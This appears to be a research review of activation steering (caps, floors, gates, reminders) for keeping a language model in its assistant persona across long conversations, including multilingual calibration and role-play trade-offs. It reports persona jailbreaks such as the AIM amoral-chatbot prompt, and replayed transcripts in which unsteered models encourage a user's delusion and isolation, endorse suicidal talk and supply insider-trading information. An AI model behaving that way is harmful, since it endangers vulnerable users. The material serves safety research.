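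Combining the gate with the floor helps, but how much it helps depends on the signal the gate uses. When the gate uses the projection, its false alarms fall on the ordinary turns with the lowest projections, which the floor moves furthest. When the gate uses an unrelated signal, such as a judge's score, most falsely flagged turns are already above the floor and don't change. However, the floor can't correct drift that the judge detects but the projection doesn't show. Herbster and colleagues didn't use a separate gate, but when many ordinary tokens fell on the wrong side of the threshold, they found a similar advantage for edits that shrink near it.

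The developer could instead make the gate more cautious. Suppose $\pi$ is the share of turns that have drifted. The rule with the lowest expected cost is to steer when

$$\frac{\text{probability of the signal if drifted}}{\text{probability of the signal if ordinary}} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

For GAPS's second test, Fereidouni and colleagues assume that wanted and unwanted text are equally likely, which makes the right-hand side 1 if both kinds of error are equally bad. They note that developers who expect mostly harmless text could change this assumption.

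In the example, the drift rate is 2%, so the right-hand side is 49 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The best threshold then falls to 4.4, where the gate turns on correctly in about 116 turns and wrongly in 25, but misses 84 drifted turns. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold rises to about 5.9, where the gate turns on correctly in 167 turns and wrongly in about 208.

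A threshold that produces more false alarms than correct ones can be reasonable, because missing a turn in which the model encourages a delusion could be far worse than making a few ordinary replies slightly blander. But this depends on the edit being mild, so the threshold and the steering strength need to be chosen together.

The stopping rule can also make each false alarm affect more of a conversation. Once CAST's condition turns on during text generation, the method adds the behavior vector at every later step. Suppose a developer applied the same rule across turns, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each one. Among 15-turn conversations without any drift, steering would turn on in 54% of them and affect an average of 32% of turns across all of them. If the gate decided again at each turn, it would steer only 5% of turns.

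### Does a triggered correction beat a scheduled one?

Even a perfect drift detector is useful only if correcting the model when drift is detected works better than correcting it at regular intervals. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a September 2026 experiment by Leins, Haase and colleagues, tested this directly. It used written reminders rather than activation edits, but varied the timing and content of the correction separately.

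Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The student usually became gradually less like the assigned character. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

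Scheduled reminders came at three fixed points. Triggered reminders could come at up to five points, whenever the score differed from the first rating by at least about 4.3. The model saw each reminder only while writing its next reply. The reminder was either the full description of the student or two sentences telling the model to remember it. In a third version, tested only with triggered reminders, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the behaviors that had changed.

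| Reminder | Typical number | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.6 | – |
| Scheduled, two sentences | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Triggered, two sentences | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Scheduled, full description | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Triggered, full description | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Triggered, specific behaviors | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

Triggering made little difference, slowing the decline by an average of 0.11 points per rating (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.29). It didn't save effort either, since the same reminders were usually given more often when triggered than when scheduled.

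The specific instructions did far better, but this doesn't show that the trigger helped, because the first and last rows of reminders differ in both when the model receives help and what the help contains. The full description shows the effect of timing more clearly, since its content was the same on both schedules, and the two schedules performed almost equally. Leins and colleagues didn't test the specific instructions on a fixed schedule, so those instructions might have worked just as well without a trigger.

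The 87% figure covers only the period after reminders could begin, and the student had already lost roughly six points by then. The specific instructions used the same questionnaire items that determined the final score, so they may have led the model to display the measured symptoms without making it a more convincing student. They also required an extra model, which was given detailed ratings that the other reminders didn't use.

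The reminders' effects faded quickly. When the full description was given on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 over those that didn't, although the second figure includes the steep early decline. By contrast, the anchor that Ding and colleagues left in the conversation still worked twenty turns later. As with the reminders, the effect of a gate that stops steering as soon as the signal looks normal could fade and let the model drift again, especially if the cause is still in the conversation.

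Timing mattered less in this experiment than choosing the right tokens did for CFP and CLABS, because nearly every conversation with the student drifted and kept drifting. A reminder at a fixed time therefore almost always arrived while the model was drifting. If only 2% of an assistant's turns drift, a correction at every fourth turn would miss about three quarters of those turns and land almost entirely on ordinary ones. Triggering should be much more valuable then, provided that the alarm is accurate enough and the edit does little harm after a false alarm.

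## Tests of steering over many turns

The evidence that capping can hold the assistant persona through a whole conversation comes from four replayed transcripts. Larger studies have followed steered models for ten or twenty turns, but they steered toward topics or values, and none compared fixed addition, capping and a gate along the same direction. When steering failed over time in these studies, the steered trait tended either to fade from fluent text or to stay strong while the text became incoherent.

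### Four conversations replayed with a cap

Lu and colleagues produced conversations likely to draw worrying replies from an unsteered model, with either a person or another AI model writing the user's messages. They then sent the same user messages, in the same order, to a model with the chosen cap applied to every token.

In the insider-trading conversation described earlier, the unsteered Qwen plays an information broker and gives out unethical information. Its projection starts far below the assistant's normal range. With the cap, the projection stays within that range from the start, and Qwen still plays the broker but refuses the harmful requests or suggests ethical alternatives.

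In the conversation with the user who thought they had discovered something about AI sentience, Qwen hedges at first. As the user keeps insisting that something more than pattern matching is going on, the projection falls and stays low. By the end, Qwen is calling the user a pioneer and dismissing a relative's concern. With capping, Qwen discusses AI consciousness more cautiously and nudges the user toward healthier behavior. Lu and colleagues prefer this kind of hedging to a flat denial that an AI could have experiences.

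The last two users are isolated and in distress. One tells Qwen about a traumatic experience they are afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen's projection slowly falls as the model presents itself as a companion who will always be there and supports the user's idea of going off-grid. When the user says they will never talk to anyone else again, Qwen promises not to ask them to change that. It also misses a possible reference to suicide. The other user grows attached to Llama, which is careful at first but later claims a special relationship with them. Llama's projection also falls. When the user talks of leaving the world behind, Llama endorses the idea.

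With the cap, both models still offer support but encourage the user to connect with other people, and Llama treats the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim these are the best possible replies to someone in crisis.

In Qwen, the cap acts on layers 46 to 53, but Lu and colleagues tracked these conversations at the middle layer, around layer 32. The cap can affect that layer only by changing the text. If they measured the capped replays at the same layer, the projections' return to normal means that the new replies look more like an assistant's.

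### What a replay leaves out

Four selected cases can make a cap look more effective than it is. A model's output is partly random, so a conversation chosen because the model behaved badly will often go better when rerun, even without steering. Suppose a model endorses a user's delusion in 60% of runs. If a researcher picks one of the runs where it did so and replays it with a cap that has no effect, there is still a 40% chance that the model won't endorse the delusion and the cap will appear to have worked.

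At that rate, four rescues out of four would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But Lu and colleagues also used these case studies to check that their chosen setting reduced harm consistently. They would presumably have dropped a setting that failed, so the cases are partly tuning data and can't serve as an independent test. Running each conversation many times with and without the cap would give a much better estimate of the cap's effect. Lu and colleagues report a rate from repeated runs only for the fake-passport question in the insider-trading case, and only without the cap.

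The other problem is that the user can't react. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models keep up with a user's changing requirements, criticizes scripted and replayed users because they fix the user's side of the conversation before the tested model has replied. In the replay with the isolated Qwen user, the vow never to talk to anyone else again was originally a response to a model that had encouraged withdrawal, but the capped model had been suggesting that the user talk to other people. A live user might have taken that advice and called a friend, which would have made the rest of the conversation easier. Or they might have accused Qwen of turning cold and demanded the old warmth back, pressure that the replay never applies.

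Replays do have the advantage that both versions of the model face exactly the same messages. The user also keeps escalating however sensible the replies are, which makes it more significant that the capped models held up. Lu and colleagues found that reusing the messages did not badly disrupt the flow of the conversations.

### Twenty turns on one topic

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the October 2026 study of cleaned steering vectors, ran a more systematic test that steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation. Each method was tested in 30 conversations of 20 turns. Each conversation began with an ordinary instruction, followed by 19 fixed messages that fit any subject but depended on the earlier replies to make sense. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply counted as a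 success if it scored at least 1 on both.

The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three:

| Method | How it steers | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) | adds a vector cleaned by projecting it onto a subspace specific to the concept | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) | adds a vector from subtraction | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
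| RepE | adds the main direction separating the concept from a contrast set | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |
| PCA | adds a vector from the directions along which the concept's examples vary most | 9% → 4% | 100% → 100% | 9% → 4% |
| Linear-AcT | shifts and rescales each entry of the activation | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| SEA | keeps the parts of the activation aligned with the concept | 2% → 0% | 100% → 98% | 2% → 0% |
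| System prompt | asks for the concept in words | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | – | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The study groups Linear-AcT and SEA as projection methods, but neither has a threshold that leaves some tokens unchanged, so the study does not test capping.

CCS and CAA both add one vector to every token at one layer, with a length set as a fraction of the activation's own length. After 20 turns, CCS was still mostly succeeding, while CAA had collapsed into repetition, so whether fixed addition keeps working over many turns can depend on the vector. Like the CAA vector, the Assistant Axis is computed by subtraction, but it averages over hundreds of roles.

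With CAA, half of the replies contained the concept throughout the conversation, but almost none of the late ones were fluent. Replies under the system prompt stayed perfectly fluent but mentioned the concept less and less. Measuring only the concept would not have revealed CAA's loss of fluency.

The researchers chose each method's settings from its performance at the first turn. Developers usually tune steering this way, but it probably puts strong additive vectors at a disadvantage later on. By turn 20, the model is reading 19 of its own steered replies, along with the cached edits from them, and steering adds the same vector again. A weaker CAA vector might have scored lower at first but stayed effective for longer. The study therefore shows that performance on single replies is a poor guide to choosing a strength for long conversations, but not that fixed addition along that direction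 must fail. Herbster and colleagues' self-play test suggested the same.

CCS has a milder version of the same problem. Over the 20 turns, the concept became slightly more common while fluency fell by 15 points, with no sign that the fall had stopped. CCS's final lead over the system prompt, 80% against 71%, could easily be due to chance because each method was tested on only 30 conversations.

### A threshold that weakens over ten turns

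*DIAL* (2026) provides the closest thing to a long test of a floor. It is a method for setting how strongly a model follows a written instruction. For each token, a small trained network takes the instruction and the recent activations and produces a direction and a threshold. The method then applies a floor at that threshold along the direction and adjusts the activation's length.

The test put ten unrelated requests in one conversation and specified a concept only once. On a scale from 0 to 2, *DIAL*'s concept score fell from 1.55 at the first turn to 1.13 at the second and 0.69 at the tenth. A written instruction in the first message did worse, falling from 1.44 to 0.20, about the level of an unsteered model. Over turns 2 to 10, *DIAL* scored 0.65 lower than when it answered the same requests separately, so the conversation history must have caused the decline.

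The decline seems to come from training on single replies. When the researchers added one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests, the overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original version's score fell to 0.75 by the tenth. This score also counts fluency and relevance. Lu and colleagues calibrated their cap on replies to single questions, so a threshold calibrated on long conversations might work better over many turns, though nobody seems to have tried this for the Assistant Axis.

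*DIAL* also shows that a floor may edit most tokens when a lot of steering is needed. In a separate test with personas such as "humorous", the floor edited 77% to 99% of tokens at the same strength setting, depending on the model. At a quarter of that setting, it edited 12% to 67%.

The written instruction's effect faded much faster here than in the 20-turn study. One likely reason is that the 20-turn study's follow-ups kept referring back to earlier replies, which already contained the concept, while *DIAL*'s requests changed the subject every time. Restating the instruction in every user message helped a great deal, giving a concept score of 1.27 at the tenth turn, and adding *DIAL* raised that to 1.62. A persona test should therefore include a repeated written reminder for comparison, or it will overstate the benefit of activation steering.

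### When the user pushes the other way

The simulated users in those two studies didn't resist the steering. In *Model vs. User* (October 2026), Liscio and colleagues had one model play a user who argued for a value, and steered the assistant toward either the same value or the opposing one. The opposing pairs were independence versus security, and concern for others versus personal power. Each conversation lasted ten turns, with Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B as the assistant.

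They compared four methods:

- System prompting (SP) gives the assistant a standing instruction to favor the value.
- Adaptive system prompting (ASP) has another model check every reply and adds a corrective instruction when the reply drifts, with firmer wording for larger drift.
- Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) is ordinary fixed addition.
- Soft Contrastive Activation Addition (SCAA) adds the same vector through the soft gate described earlier, so the push weakens as the projection rises.

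To track the assistant's values, the researchers trained a linear probe, which estimates from an activation how strongly a text expresses each value. After every reply, they ran the conversation through the model again without steering and applied the probe. This keeps the added vector from raising its own score directly. If $A_t$ is the score for the first value minus the score for the second at turn $t$, and $T$ is the number of turns, their two summaries of a conversation are

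$$\text{Temporal Effect} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t, \qquad \text{Net Drift} = A_T - A_1$$

Without steering, all three models favored independence and concern for others. When the assistant's steering and the user promoted opposing values, the value the model already favored prevailed in an average of 39 of 48 cases, regardless of which side promoted it. This is mildly encouraging for holding an assistant persona, where steering pushes toward the model's default and the user pushes away from it. But a model's preference between two values may not predict how firmly it keeps its character, and the results varied considerably around that average.

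In one condition, a system prompt told Qwen to favor independence while the user argued for security. Qwen's score began at 2.10, dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. If the later turns averaged 0.25, the average for the whole conversation would be about 0.44, and nearly half of that would come from the first reply. A model that scored 0.44 at every turn would have the same average, so the steering would count as successful in both cases, even though Qwen's had almost disappeared by the second reply.

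Net drift shows the drop, but it must be compared with a control. Under the same pressure from the user, Qwen's score fell by 1.96 with the system prompt and by 1.18 with no steering of the assistant. More than half of the decline would therefore have happened without the system prompt, partly because the fixed opening message drew a strong first reply in every condition.

Steering activations held the values better than prompts did in several conditions, but it could wreck the text. A judge scored coherence from 0 to 100. These are the scores when the researchers steered toward security and the user argued for independence:

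| Model | No steering or user pressure | SP | ASP | CAA | SCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.5 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 21.5 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 28.4 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.1 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 77.8 | 87.0 |

Low scores mostly came from replies that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Steering the other way, toward independence, left coherence close to normal. Both Llama models lost coherence when the researchers steered them toward concern for others, which they already favored, so steering toward a model's default is not always safe.

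The soft gate reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The comparison was also unfair, because the soft gate always pushes less than the fixed vector at the same coefficient. A weaker fixed vector might have done just as well, but the study didn't compare the two methods at settings where their steering effects were equal.

### Holding a projection, a concept or a character

An internal score can stay steady while the model produces nonsense. When both the steering and the user pushed Qwen toward security, the fixed vector and the system prompt had almost the same net drift, −0.06 and −0.09, but coherence was 25 with the vector and 79 with the prompt. The probe's scores didn't show whether the model was still arguing for security or stuck in a loop. The projection onto the Assistant Axis can also be misleading. Ding and colleagues restored it without restoring Qwen's usual answers.

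Holding a concept is closer to what a user sees, but it is still much simpler than holding a character. The 20-turn study counted a method as successful if the model kept bringing up islands, whatever the conversation was about. An assistant's character has nothing comparable that should appear in every reply. The same assistant should be brief with a programmer, be gentle with someone who is grieving, refuse to help with a fake passport and agree to play a pirate for a child. A model that announced in every reply that it was a helpful AI assistant would get a perfect concept score and be tiresome to use. If CCS were used to hold a persona, its rising concept score and falling fluency could similarly mean that replies become more recognizably assistant-like and less useful.

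Researchers therefore need to judge character by what the model does when different situations call for different replies, not just by asking it every few turns who it is. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites earlier findings that models can still describe an assigned persona correctly when asked, even as their behavior in open conversation drifts from it. Lu and colleagues' replays come closest to testing character, because a good reply there depends on noticing what has happened to the user.

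### The missing test

To settle which form of steering works best, researchers would need to run live conversations with the same model and the same Assistant Axis, changing only the rule for applying it. Each group of conversations would use fixed addition, a cap, a gate, a repeated written reminder or no steering. Steering should act on the same layers where possible, and the software should handle the cache identically in every group.

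The simulated users would have to respond to what the model wrote. Chen and colleagues found that a freely improvising simulator could wander from its scenario or reveal facts too early, while a script couldn't adapt. They used one model to interpret the assistant's reply, fixed rules to choose what the user does next, and another model to write the user's message. For a persona test, the rules might make a lonely user withdraw further after encouragement, but hesitate after a suggestion to call a friend.

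*PersonaChatBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests chat assistants with simulated users. To keep live conversations comparable, it starts every condition in most domains from one saved opening question and reply, then lets the conversations diverge. It also hides the grading criteria from the simulated user, which might otherwise direct the conversation toward them.

The hardest step is tuning the three forms to equal persona retention. Let $D_0$ be the share of late replies that have drifted without steering, and $D_m$ the share with method $m$. The reduction is

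$$r_m = 1 - \frac{D_m}{D_0}$$

If 40% of late replies drift without steering, a target of $r = 0.5$ means the researchers adjust each method until 20% do. They should measure drift in the last few turns, because a strong first reply can hide later decay, and tune on whole conversations that they don't use again. Some methods may not reach the target, because a gate can't correct drift that it fails to detect, and raising a cap's threshold may stop helping. If any method falls short, the fairest comparison is at the largest reduction in drift that every method can reach.

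The judges that measure drift should also be separate from the gate. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the same score was used to control the gate and measure drift. A judge that has read a disturbing conversation may also grade the next reply more harshly. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of how to evaluate role-play, checks for this by keeping the replies fixed and swapping the history that the judge sees. If the scores change, the judge is responding partly to the history.

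Among methods that hold the assistant persona equally well, the best is the one that changes ordinary conversations least. The test conversations should include coding, everyday advice, creative writing and harmless role-play. Steering toward the assistant is most likely to do damage in the last two. Judges could compare steered and unsteered conversations without knowing which is which. They should also compare pairs of unsteered conversations, because two runs of the same model differ even without steering, and that difference is the baseline for judging the effect of steering.

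Such a test would be manageable in size. With about 430 ordinary conversations per method, researchers would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that spoils 5% of them from one that spoils 10%. A similar number of drift-prone conversations would usually be enough to confirm that two equally effective methods have drift rates within ten percentage points of each other. Testing an unsteered model and the three forms of steering would require roughly 3,400 conversations in total, slightly fewer than the 3,600 or so that Lu and colleagues generated to measure drift. Including the written reminder would add about 860.

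Simulated users would still make the results somewhat too optimistic. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones and found that simulated users tend to leave out the misunderstandings and other friction that real people introduce. Volunteers could replace simulated users in the ordinary conversations. Exposing people in real distress to an unsteered model known to encourage isolation would be much harder to justify, so evidence on those conversations will probably have to come from simulations.

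## Where a threshold misjudges ordinary behavior

When a threshold is calibrated on one kind of conversation, ordinary replies in another kind can fall below it and be treated as drift. For example, Qwen's ordinary replies to Swahili messages have an average projection below the published threshold. Stories, requested roles and emotional support can also lower the projection, and in those cases the user may want the model to depart from its default persona.

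### The normal assistant in 31 languages

In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues extracted a separate Assistant Axis in Qwen 3 32B for English and each of 30 other languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translated the role prompts and questions, and no native speaker checked the translations. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive. That share is a rough measure of how much text in each language a model has had to learn from.

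| Share of web pages | Languages | Average similarity to English axis | Role replies fully in character | Distance from default to harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82% | 0.080 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68% | 0.072 |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 38% | 0.057 |

The last column is a fraction of the typical activation length and covers only eight languages.

Individual similarities range from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and measurement noise explains little of that range. Two separate extractions agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, and allowing for noise in both axes raises Swahili's similarity from 0.378 to only about 0.41. Qwen got fully into character less often in languages with little web text, which left fewer replies to average, but the link between web text and similarity was just as strong when the researchers kept every reply.

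Most of these directions still seem to represent an assistant. Yoo and colleagues estimated which words each direction makes the model more likely to produce. In 30 of the 31 languages, the best match was a noun for something offered or prescribed, such as "recommendations" or "policies". Chinese was the exception. Its axis has a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, although Chinese has plenty of web text. One of the words at its assistant end was "adherence", and the researchers suggest that the Chinese assistant may be defined partly by following rules.

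The published cap's effect on these assistants can be estimated by projecting each language's average default activation onto the English axis at the eight capped layers, subtracting the threshold at each layer and averaging the differences. Only English averaged above zero. The other 30 languages fell below, and those with less web text tended to fall further (rank correlation 0.831).

Yoo and colleagues measured these positions but did not run the cap in the other languages. Their results show that the cap would change the model's activations there even when it is behaving as the normal assistant, but they don't show whether this would harm its replies. The changes might help, since earlier research found that models comply with harmful requests more often in languages with less training text.

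The edits could be large, though. In the earlier example, ordinary tokens average 10, and a floor at 10 moves them by 0.80 on average. If tokens in another language average 7 with the same spread, the floor edits 93% of them and the average move is about 3.1, so the cap behaves much like fixed addition.

Some of the shortfall may come from shorter activations rather than a different persona. At the middle layer, the average activation length ranged from 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese, so at the same angle to the axis, an average-length Greek activation would have a projection about a third smaller than a Chinese one. Chinese also has the default state closest to English, which fits this explanation. Yoo and colleagues corrected the lengths of the axes for this effect but reported the default positions in raw units. A cap based on cosine similarity would avoid this problem.

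### Adding the axis in nine languages

Yoo and colleagues tested fixed addition by combining a jailbreak called AIM, which tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, with 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They added the language's own axis, the English axis or a random direction, and scaled the added vector to the typical activation length in that language.

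Without steering, Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the harmful requests. A strong push toward the assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and a push away raised it to 57.7%. The choice of axis mattered much less. Pushing away from the assistant along the language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than pushing along the English one. Pushing toward the assistant along the own-language axis reduced harmful help more at every strength, but the difference was statistically clear at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points.

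The English direction therefore works fairly well even where it differs a lot from the local one. This doesn't validate the English threshold, because fixed addition doesn't use a threshold.

Even a well-chosen local threshold may be less accurate in languages with little web text. In the unsteered jailbreak replies, the distance along the English axis between the default state and harmful replies averaged 12.7 units in the languages with the most web text and 7.6 in those with the least, about 40% less. In the earlier example, a floor midway between ordinary and role-play tokens misjudged about 7% of each. If the gap between them shrank by 40% and the spread stayed the same, the floor would misjudge about 18% of each. The distances were measured in only two or three languages per group, so the size of this effect is quite uncertain.

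### New tasks need new thresholds too

Meek and colleagues had to choose new settings when they moved from coding to natural-language tasks, because the activations had a different distribution. For the specification vector, the floor was at most 16.5 on coding tasks and 40 on natural-language tasks.

Setting a threshold for each kind of task takes little data. The 91 examples Meek and colleagues used would be enough to estimate the average projection to within about a fifth of a standard deviation. Choosing which threshold to apply is harder for a chatbot than it was for Meek and colleagues, who knew in advance which kind of task they were steering. A chatbot's user may go from asking about a spreadsheet to talking about a bereavement in one conversation.

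Recalibrating by subject also risks building the model's drift into the threshold, a risk that is smaller when recalibrating by language. Replies in therapy-like conversations have low projections partly because models drift there. If a developer sets the threshold at the average projection of those replies, the cap will allow a typical amount of drift. For such subjects, the threshold should come from replies that people have judged good, even if the model rarely writes them.

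### Where should the baseline come from?

The simplest fix for languages is to keep the English direction and set a separate threshold for each language. The software then only has to identify the language and look up a number. Computing a separate direction for each language takes more work and requires role-play replies, which Qwen produced least reliably in the languages that differ most from English. These directions also improved steering only a little, so separate thresholds seem the better place to start. Chinese might justify its own direction if the assistant really is a somewhat different character in Chinese.

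A developer could instead measure the projection over the first few replies and allow it to fall by a set amount, so that the threshold adjusts to the language automatically. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating conversations between characters, uses a similar baseline. It asks the model a few questions before the conversation begins, such as what motivates it at this stage of life, then repeats them later and measures how much the answers have changed. Repeating the questions keeps the subject constant, but ordinary replies can change subject, so a chat that moves from a spreadsheet to poetry could look like drift.

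A threshold set relative to the model's first replies also fails if the model has already left the Assistant persona in those replies. In the insider-trading case that Lu and colleagues replayed, the information broker persona would count as normal under such a threshold.

Updating the baseline during the conversation handles changes of subject, but the baseline can then follow the drift. Suppose it is a running average that moves a fifth of the way toward each new reply, and a gate turns on when a reply falls more than 2 below it. If the projection falls by a steady amount $g$ each turn, the gap between the baseline and the next reply approaches

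$$\frac{g}{\beta} = \frac{0.3}{0.2} = 1.5$$

for a fall of 0.3 per turn and an update rate $\beta$ of 0.2. Over twenty turns, the projection drops from 10 to 4 and the gate never turns on.

Combining a fixed starting baseline with an absolute minimum for each language would catch both conversations that start outside the Assistant persona and those that gradually drift out of it. It would still misclassify some changes of subject, and nobody seems to have tested it on the Assistant Axis.

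### Stories and requested roles

Many people use chatbots because the chatbots can play characters other than an assistant. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how young people use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for creative writing, testing boundaries and emotional play. One user's plot grew to the length of three books. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Reddit users say the same service helps them with writer's block. These people chose a product built for role-play, so the studies are evidence of demand for characters, but they don't measure how often people ask a general assistant to play one.

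Steering toward the assistant could plausibly weaken this kind of writing. Yoo and colleagues compared each language's axis with interpretable features, and in 24 of the 31 languages the role-play end matched a feature for vivid, poetic writing. Danilov and colleagues found two features in Gemma-3-4B-IT that seem to separate writing as a character from writing about one. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote like an assistant attempting a story, with simpler characters and often a preamble.

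One of those features was active in every story and in nearly every reply for three of the four roles, but in only 4% of default assistant replies. Those default replies often followed strong emotion from the user. In the group of replies to user stress most strongly linked to the feature, it was active 23% of the time, and some replies became theatrical, with stage directions. A threshold on such a feature can't distinguish a story that a user requested from a performance that a stressed user didn't want. The experiments used strong suppression in a small model rather than a cap, so they indicate a possible side effect but not its likely size.

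A requested role may also change a model less deeply than its replies suggest. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that models can fluently assert a character's false beliefs while representing those beliefs internally as false, and that they retract the claims under pressure. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behavior leads to bad behavior in unrelated areas, altered the models' representation of truth much more than role-playing did. This supports treating a requested role as a performance, although a user who acts on a false statement can be harmed whether or not the model believes it.

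*ANIMASK* (2026) replayed 40 stories with six unsteered models playing the characters. The characters stayed recognizable, but when a character differed from a model's default behavior, the default limited what the character did. Steering a model further toward the assistant may flatten characters that are already too mild. The models' default restraint is not enough for safety, however, since Lu and colleagues' persona jailbreaks succeeded most of the time against unsteered models.

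Developers also need models to play non-assistant roles, such as the user in a test of another chatbot. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that the direction for the user role points away from 20 assistant-like traits, such as being helpful. Adding this direction raised the share of simulated users who broke off the conversation from 48% to 67%, though they rarely did so at the right moment. A floor on the Assistant Axis would probably push the other way, so capping a model in every setting could make it worse at simulating users for these tests.

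### Warmth and talk about AI experience

It isn't clear whether capping makes a model colder. Lu and colleagues found that Llama's default assistant is closest to traits like *patient*, *generous* and *supportive*, while Gemma's is closest to *calm* and *methodical*. Pulling each model toward its own default might keep Llama warm but make Gemma more clinical. In Qwen, the third principal component roughly separates caregivers and counselors from hackers and robots, and it is at right angles to the first. This suggests that warmth can vary fairly independently of how assistant-like the model is.

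Yoo and colleagues' findings are less reassuring. In 18 languages, the assistant end of the axis matched a feature for vocabulary about coping behavior and trauma symptoms. In 24, the role-play end matched a feature for language about healing and emotional support. A capped Qwen might therefore discuss symptoms with someone who wanted comfort. This is weak evidence, because another model wrote the feature descriptions from mostly English text.

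Adding an empathy vector to compensate would probably not be simple. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* that steering can increase expressed empathy, but steering one part of empathy also shifts the others. Persona prompts also changed the empathy scores substantially, but the study's directions captured only about 3% of the squared change in activations that those prompts caused.

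Asking a model what it is like to be a language model can also lower the projection, whether the user is a philosophy student or someone losing touch with reality. In Lu and colleagues' replay, the capped Qwen still discussed AI consciousness, but the user was becoming delusional, so the replay doesn't show whether a capped model would explore the question freely with the student.

### What the benchmarks miss

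In EQ-Bench, a model rates how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel particular emotions. The capped models maintained their scores, so their ability to read emotions is probably intact. But a model can read emotions accurately and still reply in a cold, impersonal tone.

Tests of knowledge and mathematics are even less sensitive to character. When Feng and colleagues let a model choose its own personality adjustments, it chose almost none on MMLU. IFEval can detect a reply that breaks an explicit formatting rule, but not one that fails to sound like the character the model was asked to play, such as a pirate.

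Nobody seems to have published role-play or creative-writing benchmark results for a capped model. The closest evidence is that the capped Qwen still played the information broker while refusing the harmful requests. Anthropic reports that pushing models toward the assistant made them more resistant to role-play prompts, but that experiment used constant steering rather than a cap. Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offer a public demonstration where anyone can informally compare a default Llama and a capped one on the same request.

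A proper test could use CoSER, an existing benchmark that gives a model a character profile and a scene, has it act through a dialogue, and scores the result for storyline consistency, storyline quality, fidelity to the character and how human the character seems. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) used it to check whether a model kept its role-playing ability while training restored its general skills. Running CoSER on Qwen at several cap thresholds would measure how much acting ability the model loses for each gain in safety.

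### When is some loss worth accepting?

When a user is suicidal, recognizing the emergency matters more than lively prose, so a developer can reasonably steer on weaker evidence and accept stiffer replies, fewer jokes or a refusal to continue as a romantic partner.

Most roles that users request should be exempt from steering. Distance from the assistant is a poor measure of harm, as the angel and the demon show, and making a murderer's monologue in a novel blander doesn't make anyone safer. But developers can't exempt every requested role, because persona jailbreaks are requested roles too. It makes more sense to check whether the character gives the user usable help with something harmful. For example, a fictional broker can brag about his crimes without explaining a workable way to get a fake passport.

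Some roles are risky even when the user wants them and the character never gives dangerous instructions. The isolated user in Lu and colleagues' conversation welcomed a devoted companion, and some young people on Character.AI use their characters to vent as well as to have fun. A gate for these conversations should check for signs that the user is at risk, such as withdrawal from friends or talk of suicide, because the projection could be just as low when the model voices a ghost for a novelist.
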